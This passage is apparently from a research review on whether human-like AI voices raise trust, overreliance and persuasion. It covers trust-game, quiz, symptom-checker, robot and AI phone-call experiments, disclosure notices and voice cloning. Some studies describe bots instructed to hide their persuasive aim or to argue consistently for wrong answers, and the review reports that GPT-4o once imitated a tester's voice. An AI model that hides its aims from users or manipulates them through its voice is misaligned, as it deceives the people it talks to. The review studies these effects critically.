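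Broader reviews do find that people trust human-like machines more. Haresamudram and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pooled 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants, and found a medium-sized benefit. But Schreibelmayr and Mara point out that such research mostly concerns how robots look.

### Putting money on a voice

In *Trust in artificial voices*, Torre, Goslin and colleagues (2018) gave participants £8 for each round of the trust game, also called the investment game. Suppose a participant invests £6 in her partner and keeps £2. The experimenter triples the investment to £18. If the partner returns £9, the participant ends the round with £11 and the partner keeps £9. If the partner returns only £3, the participant ends with £5 and would have done better to keep her money.

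The partner was a computer program that spoke a sentence in a recorded human voice before each decision. The researchers programmed it to be either generous, always returning more than the participant had invested, or mean, always returning less. Each game lasted 20 rounds, so participants had time to learn whether their partner was generous or mean.

In the first experiment, 44 native speakers of British English played an investment game with a partner who had either a Liverpool accent or the standard accent of southern England. Earlier research had linked the southern accent with high trust and the Liverpool accent with low trust. People invested more with the southern-accented partner than with the Liverpool one when the partner was generous, but less when the partner was mean. A second experiment, with 108 people and a Birmingham accent, had the same result.

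Torre and colleagues describe a "congruency effect", in which a trustworthy voice leads people to expect trustworthy behavior. They argue that a partner who meets this expectation earns extra trust, but that one who breaks it seems deceitful and loses more trust than a partner who never sounded reliable.

The third experiment compared natural and robotic voices instead of accents, using a small humanoid robot that spoke in either a natural voice or a robotic version of it. People tended to invest more in the robotic voice when the robot was generous, though this fell just short of statistical significance. When the robot was mean, they invested more in the natural voice, but only in the second half of the game. These results fit the theory only if the robotic voice sounded more trustworthy at first. The researchers report no ratings that would show this, and it is hard to reconcile with the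 general preference for natural voices.

Knight, Lavan and colleagues (2021), who included Torre, suspected in *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours* that accents and words explained much of Torre's earlier results. Torre's recordings had included promises to repay the listener's trust, which could make a mean partner seem like a liar whatever its voice. The new study used one southern English speaker, who recorded short phrases such as "Hello, get ready" once cheerfully and once neutrally. Listeners rated the cheerful version as more trustworthy, at 5.29 out of 7 against 4.17.

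Another 80 people then played the game with one of the two versions, investing up to 10 units a round. The table shows the average investment per round in this experiment and the accent experiments.

| Experiment | Voice | Generous partner | Mean partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torre and colleagues, first | Southern English | £6.34 | £2.14 |
| | Liverpool | £5.30 | £3.06 |
| Torre and colleagues, second | Southern English | £5.81 | £3.05 |
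| | Birmingham | £5.46 | £3.56 |
| Knight and colleagues | Cheerful, rated more trustworthy | 7.68 units | 4.00 units |
| | Neutral, rated less trustworthy | 7.61 units | 4.46 units |

The cheerful voice did not reliably lead participants to invest more. A statistical comparison favoured voice having no effect on investments over the whole game, but it was inconclusive for the first round, when participants had only the voice to judge by. With 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect. Still, people can rate a voice as more trustworthy without investing more money.

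In all three experiments in the table, the partner's behaviour mattered far more than its voice. In Torre's first experiment, people invested an average of £5.80 a round in a generous partner and £2.60 in a mean one. They could correct a first impression from the voice because they learned within seconds whether their money had come back. Someone who asks an assistant about a drug interaction, a legal deadline or the date of a battle may not find out for months, if ever, that the answer was wrong, so a first impression from the voice could last much longer.

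Immediate feedback that a talking machine has performed badly may not always reduce people's trust in it. Haresamudram and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot's trustworthiness ratings held up after it failed at its task if it could speak, but fell if it was silent. This finding and Torre's could both be true, because this experiment compared speech with silence, whereas Torre compared one voice with another.

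### Pitch, pace and accent

Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues systematically reviewed 24 studies of what makes a voice sound trustworthy, 14 on human speakers and 10 on machines. Most of the studies examined pitch, and their results disagree.

Listeners who rated short English greetings on a scale tended to trust higher voices more. But when another team raised or lowered the pitch of recordings from the same Scottish set and asked people to choose between two versions, they tended to choose the lower one. Lower voices also did better in political speeches, possibly because they suggest authority. In a study of male speakers, listeners preferred a low voice for friendly statements and a high one for hostile statements, where it may have sounded less threatening.

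The evidence on machines is a little more consistent. Eight of the ten studies varied the machine's own voice. Five of these linked higher or more varied pitch with greater trust, and three found no effect of pitch. The higher voices were often faster or louder as well, so pitch may not explain the greater trust. Faster speech was trusted more in customer service, financial tasks and emergencies, perhaps because it suggests competence or urgency. For health advice, the reviewers found a trend towards trusting slower, softer and lower voices, but it rested on two studies and wasn't statistically significant.

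These studies are hard to combine. Only six of the 24 clearly defined trust, about half had fewer than 100 participants, and many relied on students. The reviewers grouped the results by setting because the overall results were inconclusive. But each setting had only two or three studies of machines, so the patterns could easily be due to chance. They are weak evidence for choosing a slow, low voice for a medical assistant, for example.

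Gender has no simple effect either. Several of the studies of human speakers found the same pitch preference for men's and women's voices. One study of medication advice found that people preferred a female-sounding assistant, but both studies of financial tasks used only women's voices, so they can't show whether men's voices would have done as well.

The evidence that accent matters is stronger. It includes Torre's results and the lower ratings that Californian students gave a tutor with a Spanish accent. Accent may matter partly because of its similarity to the listener's own. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues describe a study in which people preferred voice assistants that shared their accent, regardless of the assistant's actual expertise. An assistant that used a clone of the listener's voice would maximize that similarity.

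## Whether people follow a human-like voice when it is wrong

The best evidence on overreliance comes from experiments that record what people decide rather than how they rate a system, because trusting a voice harms people only if they act on its bad advice. In one quiz experiment, people changed their answers more often after hearing hints in a human voice than after reading them. But together, the experiments don't establish that human-like voices cause overreliance. Most measured how often people followed advice without separating good advice from bad, and the differences between human-like and machine-like voices were mostly too small or too uncertain to rely on.

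### When it pays to accept more advice

Accepting more advice isn't a mistake in itself. Suppose a machine answers a share *p* of questions correctly, and a woman working alone would get a share *u* of them right. She takes the machine's answer on a share *a* of the questions and gives her own on the rest. If she is equally accurate on the questions the machine gets right and the ones it gets wrong, her overall accuracy is:

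*ap* + (1 − *a*)*u*

Now a more appealing voice leads her to take the machine's answer more often, by an amount *d* that is the same for right and wrong advice. Her accuracy becomes:

(*a* + *d*)*p* + (1 − *a* − *d*)*u*

Her accuracy changes by *d*(*p* − *u*), so the voice helps her if the machine is more accurate than she is and hurts her if it is less accurate.

Suppose *u* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.1. Out of 100 questions, she relies on the machine for ten more, six of which she would have got right herself. If *p* is 0.9, the machine gets nine of the ten right and her accuracy rises by three percentage points. If *p* is 0.5, it gets five right and her accuracy falls by one point.

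In both cases she accepts 10 percentage points more of the machine's wrong answers. This is a rise in overreliance, even though she does better overall when *p* is 0.9. So a finding that a voice increases overreliance doesn't show whether people are worse off with it.

The assumption that *d* is the same for right and wrong advice can be nearly true. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment without voices, in which an AI adviser was right three-quarters of the time. A richer presentation of its advice made people more compliant but no better at spotting errors. They accepted 77.4% of its correct recommendations instead of 67.8%, and 64.6% of its wrong ones instead of 56.2%. In every 100 decisions, that is about seven more correct recommendations accepted and two more wrong ones.

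The accuracy *p* varies a great deal between systems. Goodman's *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust* cites a 2015 audit of 23 symptom checkers, which gave accurate advice on what level of care to seek in only 57% of cases. Someone who would be right 60% of the time on her own would be right slightly less often if she followed such a tool more. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so a voice that made people follow a good model more closely might help them on average.

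But the formula treats all errors as equally bad, so an average can hide a serious one. Nine better answers about train times don't make up for one wrong answer about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The formula also assumes that the extra answers she accepts are typical. If a voice sways her mainly when she is unsure, her own answers to those questions would have been worse than usual, so she loses less by deferring.

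A study of accuracy alone can therefore miss a change in reliance. If *p* and *u* are close, accuracy barely changes however much more advice people accept. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), 88 people got advice from three AI advisers with photographs of faces, human names and a conversational style. Their decisions were about as accurate as those of people who had three plain AI advisers. This result alone doesn't rule out that the human features changed how much people relied on the advice.

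### Misleading hints in a quiz

In *Trust Me on This One*, Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021) gave 163 people an online general-knowledge quiz with an AI assistant, which was really a set of prepared hints. After each answer, the assistant offered a hint, and participants could change their answer. A third of them read the hints, a third heard them in a machine-like synthetic voice built into Apple's computers, and a third heard them from a voice actor who sometimes added an "oh" or an "uhm".

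The assistant never confirmed an answer. It either offered facts that were true but often misleading, or expressed doubt. When people were asked how many rings are on the Olympic flag, it said that the rings represent the continents and that there are seven continents. (The flag has five rings.) When people correctly said that Earth is the third planet from the sun, it told them it thought they were wrong.

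Participants changed 19.4% of their answers when they read the hints, 23.1% when they heard the synthetic voice and 30.0% when they heard the actor. Only the difference between the actor and the text was statistically significant. That difference may have a social cause, but a spoken hint is also harder to overlook than a line of text.

The comparison between the two voices is inconclusive. The actor led by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5 points in the synthetic voice's favour to 16 in the actor's. The synthetic voice's result fell between those for the actor and text, and chance could account for its distance from either. Schreuter and her colleagues suggest that the two voices must differ because only the actor did significantly better than text, but that result doesn't establish a difference between the voices. They do cite a 2010 trivia experiment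 by Lee, in which players followed a human-sounding voice more than a robotic one.

The researchers counted every change of answer, for better or worse. Given the hints, many changes must have been for the worse, but not all. For example, someone who thought Tokyo was the most populous of four cities heard the population of Shanghai, the answer the quiz counted as correct. The 30% figure therefore measures how easily people changed their minds and is only a rough guide to overreliance.

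People who said they knew about AI changed their answers less often, perhaps because they better understood how such an assistant could go wrong.

### A talking symptom checker

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tested spoken medical advice on 81 people. For each of eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation from what was supposedly an AI symptom checker, and chose again. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance. Half supported the participant's first choice, and half argued for a different diagnosis.

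For four of the cases, participants heard an expressive female voice with audible breaths and hesitations such as "ähm", the German "um". For the other four, they heard a flat synthetic voice, which the researchers had lowered and slowed slightly. Apart from the hesitations, the wording was the same.

Participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the checker's recommendation contradicted them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed with them. Anyone who pays attention to advice will change their mind more often after disagreement than after agreement, though the paper treats this gap as part of a confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports what one already believes. The 45.7% is more striking, because the checker based its recommendations only on what the participant had just chosen.

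The confidence ratings are better evidence of bias. Agreement raised confidence from 4.46 to 5.42, while disagreement lowered it only from 4.42 to 4.34. The second change was small because people who kept their diagnosis became a little less confident in it, while those who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found no detectable difference between the voices in any of this. Yet participants rated the expressive voice as warmer, more human-like and more trustworthy. They rated the two voices as equally competent, and people may care most about competence when they want a diagnosis.

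This null result does not rule out a moderate effect. Each person heard only two contradicting recommendations in each voice, or 162 per voice across the study. Under the paper's statistical model, a typical participant switched about 45% of the time when the expressive voice contradicted them and about 42% of the time when the flat one did. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a ten-point rise like the one in the worked example above.

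The paper's formal test is even less informative. It compares the gap between contradiction and agreement for the two voices, but only four of the 324 agreeing recommendations led anyone to change, so the estimated ratio of 3.66 has a confidence interval from 0.34 to 38.99. The evidence on confidence is firmer. The voices' effects differed by 0.05 points, and a difference of more than about a third of a point in either direction is unlikely.

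Even a clear difference between the voices wouldn't have been evidence of overreliance, because the study had no correct diagnoses to compare answers against. A participant who switched diagnoses may have moved to a better or a worse one. The researchers, who are not doctors, wrote the cases from an artificially generated dataset and didn't have a clinician check them.

The study also used a convenience sample. Sixteen participants joined at a live event in return for a slice of pizza, and the rest came through the researchers' extended personal networks. About 85% were under 35, and none were making decisions about their own health. Participants rated both voices as fairly artificial, so the experiment provides little evidence about voices as lifelike as the best ones available now.

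Goodman varied the apparent age and gender of a medical assistant's voice instead of its realism. She had 150 people, half young adults and half aged 65 or over, listen to four voices giving equivalent advice about when to seek care. The voice had only a small effect on trust and on how likely people said they were to follow the advice, but people trusted a voice more if they felt it was similar to them. Goodman measured what people said they would do, which is weaker evidence than the switches that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues recorded.

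### Two voices side by side

In *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024) found that voice quality affected which meals people chose. They asked 101 people to choose the more appealing of two meals, four times. For 73 of them, an older kind of synthetic voice presented one meal in each pair and a more natural "neural" voice presented the other. The meals were similar in broad dietary terms, and the researchers swapped which voice presented which meal. People tended to choose the meal that the neural voice described, with a small to medium effect.

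Afterwards, participants rated seven possible influences on their choices, such as the ingredients and whether they had enjoyed similar dishes before. They gave the lowest rating to the way the assistant presented the meals. Dubiel and colleagues therefore warn that a company could steer customers by presenting its preferred option in a more attractive voice.

The neural voices were also faster, at 150 and 180 words a minute compared with 100. A separate group of 50 listeners found them easier to understand and more enjoyable. Participants may simply have taken in more of the description when they heard it in a neural voice.

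Neither meal was a wrong answer, so this isn't overreliance. It does suggest that a voice might have most influence when people have little else to go on, as when choosing between two equally good dinners, and when they hear the voices one after the other, which makes the contrast obvious. In the symptom study, participants had a diagnosis of their own to defend and heard reasons for a different one, always in a single voice.

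### Robots that make mistakes

*Influence of Robots' Voice Naturalness on Trust and Compliance* (Becker, Braach and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing overreliance directly. Sixty people first helped pick a natural and a mechanical voice. Another 68 then worked with a robot assistant to play Battleship, in which players guess where an opponent has hidden ships on a grid. The robot repeatedly gave bad advice, and participants were more likely to rely on it if it had the natural voice.

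This looks like overreliance, yet Becker and colleagues found no direct effect on trust and concluded that natural voices might not lead to overreliance. The game itself may explain part of the tension. On the usual Battleship board, ships cover 17 of the 100 squares, so a blind first shot misses about five times in six. An adviser that was wrong half the time would still be worth following, because *u* in the formula is so low that even a poor *p* can exceed it. A player who kept listening to the robot after several misses may have been playing sensibly, depending on whether its suggestions hit more often than her own guesses.

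The natural voice was also easier to understand. That alone could raise compliance, since a player who mishears "B7" as "D7" can't follow the advice. The two voices differed in pitch too. People can also follow advice more without trusting it more. The experiment is the best sign so far that a natural voice keeps people following an unreliable machine's advice, but it doesn't show that they would have done better by ignoring it.

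For *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair*, Romeo, Torre and colleagues (2025) sent a robot called Pepper into a maze of hanging sheets. Sixty participants directed it from the next room, using a video call to see what was in front of it. Pepper recommended a direction at each junction. Participants earned a second shopping voucher if they found a treasure in the maze and got the robot out before its battery supposedly ran out.

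Pepper's first recommendation always led to a dead end, and the researchers had programmed up to two more mistakes. After each mistake, Pepper denied being at fault, blamed its sensors and the many walls, or promised to do better. Half the participants heard Pepper's default voice, which is high, metallic and childlike, and the other half heard a modern synthetic voice that sounded like a serious adult woman speaking at the same speed.

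Romeo and colleagues report that people trusted the robot with the modern voice more during the game but indicated the opposite in questionnaires. The paper's own counts of accepted recommendations conflict with the reported result for the game.

| Pepper's response to a mistake | Default voice: advice followed | Modern voice: advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Denied fault | 145 of 180 (81%) | 141 of 157 (90%) |
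| Explained the mistake | 147 of 167 (88%) | 161 of 185 (87%) |
| Promised to do better | 158 of 181 (87%) | 146 of 184 (79%) |
| All participants | 450 of 528 (85%) | 448 of 526 (85%) |

Overall, people followed the two voices equally often. They followed the modern voice more often than the other when Pepper denied fault, and less often when it promised to improve. The paper's "main effect" of voice matches the difference among people who heard denials, and seems to describe only that group. When a statistical model lets the effect of voice vary between conditions, the figure labelled "voice" often describes only the software's baseline condition.

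The questionnaires also showed no overall difference between the voices, though participants rated the default voice higher when Pepper explained its mistakes. Each of the six groups had only ten people, so a couple of stubborn participants could have produced any of these patterns. Three people said that their own attitudes, such as being stubborn, had influenced their choices.

People followed Pepper about as often after its second mistake as before it, and 53 of the 60 said it had regained their trust. This was reasonable, because they made about 18 choices each on average, few of Pepper's recommendations were planned mistakes, and they had only the view from the robot's camera to go by. The counts of how often people followed Pepper combine good and bad recommendations, so they don't show whether either voice led more people into dead ends.

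### Deference to robots that don't speak

In the best-known demonstration of people following an unreliable robot, the robot gave directions with illuminated arms instead of speech. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had it guide 26 people to a room, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off the alarms. All 26 followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

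Maha Salem and colleagues found something similar in 2015 with a home robot that asked visitors to do odd things, such as pouring orange juice on a plant. Many visitors obeyed, and seeing the robot malfunction beforehand made little difference. That robot, too, communicated mainly through a screen, so people can defer to an unreliable machine without a human-like voice.

People who follow a robot in a fire may not be doing so out of trust. *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) points out that Robinette's team asked participants whether following the robot meant they trusted it, which may have made them more likely to say yes. People might follow the robot because they assume the building's managers put it there, or because it is the only thing offering directions.

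Weerawardhana and colleagues showed 46 people videos of robots making requests and asked whether they would comply. Their answers depended heavily on the request. When a robot with a human-like upper body told them to follow it out of a burning building, 93% said they would, but only 25% said they would hand it their identity card. For a small robot on wheels, the figures were 79% and 38%.

Both robots spoke in a recorded human voice, so the study didn't compare voices. But some participants said a "robotic" or "automated" voice would be more convincing in a fire, because it conveyed how serious the situation was and reminded them of announcements on the London Underground. For the other requests they preferred a friendly tone. If people behave as these participants predicted, making a voice more human won't always make it more persuasive.

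### Whether people find out that the advice was wrong

In the maze and in Battleship, people soon found out whether the advice was good. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this feedback matters, using a text chatbot. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the chatbot for up to five minutes each. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong one with the others.

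Participants could tell a chatbot that was always right from one that was always wrong only when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, the chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the one that was always wrong was more persuasive, at 48% compared with 38%.

This was overreliance on a large scale, and no voice was involved. A human-like voice could make it worse, but the experiments with voices haven't measured by how much. They also haven't tested whether people who never see the right answers are slower to give up on a consistently wrong adviser when it sounds human. Schreuter's quiz comes closest to testing this, since participants didn't learn the correct answers during it, and the actor's voice changed the most minds.

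Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the chatbot from the start and cut back only after they saw it make mistakes. The woman who asks about ibuprofen is unlikely to notice a mistake in time. If she takes the tablet and feels fine, she may conclude the assistant was right, when she was only lucky, and trust it more next time.

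## How voice agents persuade, and what telling people changes

Companies use AI callers to sell loans, offer work to truck drivers and chase late payments. Experiments on these calls record what people bought, accepted or paid, so they are better evidence of how people act than most laboratory studies. Some also test the simplest safeguard against a voice that passes for human, an identity notice telling the listener that the speaker is an AI. In one experiment, a notice at the start of the call eliminated most of the caller's sales, but in others it had much less effect. A notice seems to matter most when listeners had mistaken the AI for a human and the caller asks a lot of them.

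### Selling loans

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company got a sales call offering to renew their loan. Some calls came from a human and others from a voice chatbot, and both kept to a tightly structured conversation.

The bot sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff when it didn't identify itself as a bot. Disclosing this at the start reduced the purchase rate by more than 79.7%.

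The result held when Luo and colleagues allowed for people hanging up, so hang-ups weren't the only cause. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The bot was just as competent whether or not customers knew what it was, so the researchers attributed the loss to a prejudice against machines.

That may be unfair to the customers. Someone deciding whether to take on debt might reasonably want to talk to a person who can handle an unexpected question, and a structured sales call doesn't test that ability. The experiment also counted only sales and didn't measure whether the loans were good for the borrowers, so customers who declined after being told they were talking to a bot may have decided better than those who accepted without being told.

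The notice did less damage when it came later or when the customer had dealt with AI before. But a late notice is a poor safeguard, because by then the customer has listened to the pitch thinking the agent was human.

### Offering work to truck drivers

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. They randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to receive calls from one of six versions of a chatbot dispatcher. The bot asked whether the driver still ran a certain route, described a load, and checked that the truck was empty.

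The plain version had no notice and no human touches. Another gave a notice in its greeting. Three more added interjections such as "super" and "gosh", fillers such as "um" and "uh", or both. The last had interjections, fillers and the notice. The table gives estimates from Xu and colleagues' online appendix, with changes measured against the plain version. Drivers had to pick up before they could hear a notice, so "replied" presumably means that they responded to the bot after picking up.

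| Version of the bot | Drivers who replied | Drivers willing to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | about 85% | about 35% |
| Notice | −11.1 points | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 points | +10.1 points |
| Fillers | +7.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Interjections, fillers and notice | +1.8 points (not significant) | +15.0 points |

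Some of the calls also lasted longer. Xu and colleagues report that the human touches produced gains of 5.6% to 26.9% across replies, call length and willingness.

Fillers worked better alone than with interjections, which lowered drivers' willingness to take the load by about six points. This counts against Nass's idea that each added human cue strengthens people's social response. Perhaps an "um" makes a bot sound as if it is thinking, but adding a "gosh" in the same short call sounds overdone.

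Xu and colleagues suggest that the human touches can counteract the notice. The touches raised replies enough to offset the drop caused by the notice, but the notice still had an effect. Among bots with both interjections and fillers, the one that gave a notice got 5.5 points fewer replies than the one that didn't, about half the drop for the plain bot.

Among drivers who heard the notice, those who also heard interjections and fillers were about 13 points more likely to reply and 14 points more likely to be willing to take the load. If they understood the notice, they were responding to human mannerisms in something they knew was a machine, as CASA predicts.

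But they may not have understood it. In the sample recordings, the bot introduces itself with a Chinese phrase that literally means "intelligent customer service", then says in its next turn that it is the dispatcher. A driver could easily miss the first statement or take the second to mean that a person had joined the call.

Xu and colleagues think drivers trusted the more human-sounding bots more, and note that drivers also gave those bots more information. Hesitations might have helped simply by giving drivers time to take in the route.

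The platform later adopted the human touches. Among 572 drivers who got calls both before and after the change, replies rose by about 7 points and willingness to take a load by about 12. There was no comparison group, so a busier season or better loads could explain some of the rise.

### Why the notices had such different effects

The 79.7% fall in loan sales and the 11-point fall in drivers' replies aren't comparable. The first is a relative fall in purchases, while the second is a fall in percentage points, from about 85% to 74%. The closest thing to a purchase in the freight experiment is willingness to take the load. The notice had no detectable effect on that, with a margin of error of about three points either way, so the real gap between the experiments is even larger than the two figures suggest.

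The difference is probably due largely to what people committed to by saying yes. Loan customers who agreed were taking on debt, whereas drivers were only agreeing to another call. The bot told drivers that somebody would discuss the price with them later, and that person could correct any mistakes the bot had made.

The drivers also needed less from the caller. They had registered with the platform to find work, and they could easily judge a route and a type of cargo whoever read them out. A loan offer is harder to judge, so it matters more if the caller seems ignorant or indifferent. A notice only changes the beliefs of people who hadn't already guessed, so it would have less effect if many drivers recognised the bot anyway.

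Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese consumer lender that used AI callers to ask people to repay overdue debt. The AI voice was obviously synthetic, so people recognised it without being told. The lender randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers for the first four days of calls, before humans took over, and others to human callers throughout.

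On the first call they answered, borrowers who got the AI rather than a human caller were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay that day. They were also more likely to break the promises they made. Human callers recovered most of the missing money within weeks, but a small gap remained a year later. Borrowers the AI had called were also slightly more likely to be late with later payments.

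Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding, which fits the weaker version of CASA. But the AI was also a worse caller. It sorted what borrowers said into seven categories, and its conversations were 31 seconds shorter on average. So the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the caller is a machine from the effect of talking to a limited machine, and a current speech model would be much less limited.

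### Which voices persuade

In five field experiments covering 123,946 chatbot calls, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) found no voice that was best everywhere at persuading customers (*The AI Voice Assortment Problem*). Gentle and stern tones did better than a flirtatious one, and plain statements did better than questions or rhetorical phrasing. The voice's apparent age made no overall difference, and its apparent gender mattered only in combination with its tone.

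These effects also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the size or rank of the city, and whether the call came on a weekday or at a weekend. That is a lot of subgroups even for so many calls, so some of the patterns may not hold up in another company's data. The overall results are more reliable, and they suggest that designers can gain something from tone and wording, but little from picking an older or younger voice.

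*The Sound of Persuasion* had a similar result for politics. AI agents phoned 4,300 people and tried to change their minds on a political topic, using the same prompt with either a male or a female voice. The two were equally persuasive overall. Female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that clashed with stereotypes about women, while male voices had no similar disadvantage. The stereotypes that Nass found in the 1990s may therefore have weakened but not disappeared.

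None of these phone experiments compared speech with text, and the studies that do compare them disagree. In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo asked 180 people to respond to scenarios in which an assistant recommended something. Text on a screen was the most persuasive, and a smart speaker raised the most worries about security. *Is voice really persuasive?* reports an experiment in which 450 people thought a text assistant was more human-like than one that spoke, which surprised the researchers. People who saw the assistant as more human-like liked the brand more and were more inclined to buy.

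That study also found that speech could make people more aware that someone was trying to persuade them. Speech took more effort to follow than text, which may have kept listeners alert.

The quality of the speech may explain some of the disagreement. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025), 212 people talked or typed to an agent that recommended a camera. One of the voices adjusted its intonation to what the user already knew, as a speaker might stress "lighter" when telling a customer something new about a camera's weight. People who heard this voice liked the brand more than those who read text, apparently because the agent seemed more human and its advice more personal. This fits Schroeder and Epley's finding that speech loses its advantage over text when it loses its natural variation. But the result concerns people's opinion of the brand, which may not lead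 them to buy the camera.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that modern language models shifted people's views in spoken debates as well as typed ones. Only 24 people took part by voice, and they could read a transcript during the debate, so the result doesn't show whether speech or text is more persuasive.

### A caller with the listener's own voice

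*Digital Lyrebirds* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2024) tested whether people trust an agent more when it speaks in a copy of their own voice. Participants phoned a number and read a consent form aloud, which gave the researchers enough speech to copy their voices. The participants then played a one-round version of the trust game.

Each participant had $1.25 and could keep it or hand all of it to a partner. The partner could then keep the proceeds, leaving the participant with nothing, or roll a die, which paid the participant $3.50 unless it showed a one. A roll paid the participant about $2.92 on average, so handing over the money was a good bet for anyone who thought the partner was at least 43% likely to roll. Before deciding, participants heard a message, supposedly from the partner, urging them to play.

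The researchers told half the participants that their partner was another player and half that it was an AI. Half of each group heard the message in a clone of their own voice and the rest in a different voice. Participants trusted the clone significantly more, and the researchers found no evidence that being told the partner was an AI reduced this effect.

An earlier version, *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2022), gives a better idea of the size of the effect. It had 1,118 participants in seven groups. By a rough calculation from the paper's statistical model, 86% of people handed over their money after hearing a clone of their own voice, 79% after hearing a standard male voice, 83% after reading the message and 68% after no message. The clone did better than the standard voice, but not significantly better than text. The highest figure for any group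 was 89.5%, among people who heard the clone and knew it was an AI.

The notice may have had no effect because many participants could already tell they were hearing a machine. Schanke and colleagues suspect this because the clones, which they built from phone recordings, were rough. Eyal Zamir, reviewing the later version for the law journal Jotwell, points out that participants learned from the notice that their partner was a bot, but not that it was imitating them. Knowing that might well have made them more wary.

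In the earlier version, the partner always rolled the die, so trusting the clone wasn't a mistake. The study shows that a familiar voice can make people more willing to take a risk, but not that it makes them worse at telling good partners from bad ones.

A voice can gain a listener's trust by resembling their own, even if it isn't an exact copy. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, found that people rated voices similar to their own as more trustworthy and likeable. In Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun describes a similar effect on persuasion, which her team examined partly by comparing the voices of entrepreneurs and investors on the television programme *Shark Tank*. Hyun says similarity matters most when listeners have little other information.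 She also thinks a voice too close to the listener's own might seem creepy, especially if people learned that a company had matched it on purpose.

Speech models have occasionally imitated a user's voice by accident. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes a test in which the model exclaimed "No!" and continued in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices and added a separate program to cut it off if it used any other voice.

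### Fraudulent calls

Fraudsters won't tell people that they are hearing an AI, so listeners have to protect themselves. In a 2026 survey experiment, 4,100 American adults each heard a recording or read a transcript of a fraudulent call, then said whether they would comply. AI callers were as persuasive as human callers in many of the comparisons. Overall, 16.5% of people said they would comply or weren't sure, rising to 36% for one call.

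The best predictor of whether people would comply was how persuasive they found the caller. This was true whether they thought the caller was an AI or a human, so suspecting an AI doesn't seem to protect people much. The result is a correlation, though, and someone already inclined to comply would naturally describe the caller as persuasive. The participants also had no money at stake, and nobody was hurrying them.

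Listeners recognised the human callers as human less than half the time, and people who often used AI were no better at spotting AI voices than people who never did. Teaching people to listen for artificial speech therefore looks less promising than teaching them to check the request, for example by hanging up and ringing the person or bank on a number they already have.

### What a notice can correct

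The clearest evidence on why notices fail comes from a study of a text chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a particular policy. A third got no notice. Another third saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, in the spirit of a European rule that took effect in August 2026. The rest saw the same label and the bot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

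Without a notice, people moved 12.6 points towards the bot's position on a 100-point scale. With the label they moved 13.1 points, so the label made practically no difference. With both the label and the instructions, they moved only 6.3 points, argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind the bot.

The label failed even though nearly everyone who saw it remembered it. In all three groups, 98% to 99% of people knew they had been talking to an AI, so almost no one had a mistaken belief to correct. Not all of them had known the bot's purpose, and learning it changed how they listened.

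This helps explain the phone experiments. If a customer mistakes a loan bot for a human salesperson, telling her it is a bot can correct the mistake and remove whatever trust depended on it. A customer who already knows has no mistake to correct, and she may still warm to a voice that hesitates like a person's or resembles her own, if the freight and cloning results are right.

Some of the influence a bot keeps after a notice can come from its arguments rather than from a social response to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed their bot to persuade with facts and evidence, and a good argument is just as good when a machine makes it. So halving a bot's influence isn't always a gain. People who learn its purpose may discount true claims along with misleading ones.

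A spoken version of the longer notice might work less well than the written one, since a listener may forget it as the conversation continues. But its content is closer to the information that users of voice assistants lack. The woman who asks about ibuprofen already knows she is talking to an AI, so she would learn more from hearing that the assistant hasn't checked its answer against her prescription.

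## What people reveal when they speak instead of type

The experiments so far give little support to the idea that voices draw out secrets. In most of those that compare speech with text, people reveal more when they type. When the woman asks about ibuprofen, many people would expect her to say more about her drinking problem if the assistant has a warm, human-like voice, because the voice makes her feel that somebody is listening. But she has kept the problem from everyone she knows, presumably because she fears what they would think of her, and a machine that seems more like a person might bring back that fear.

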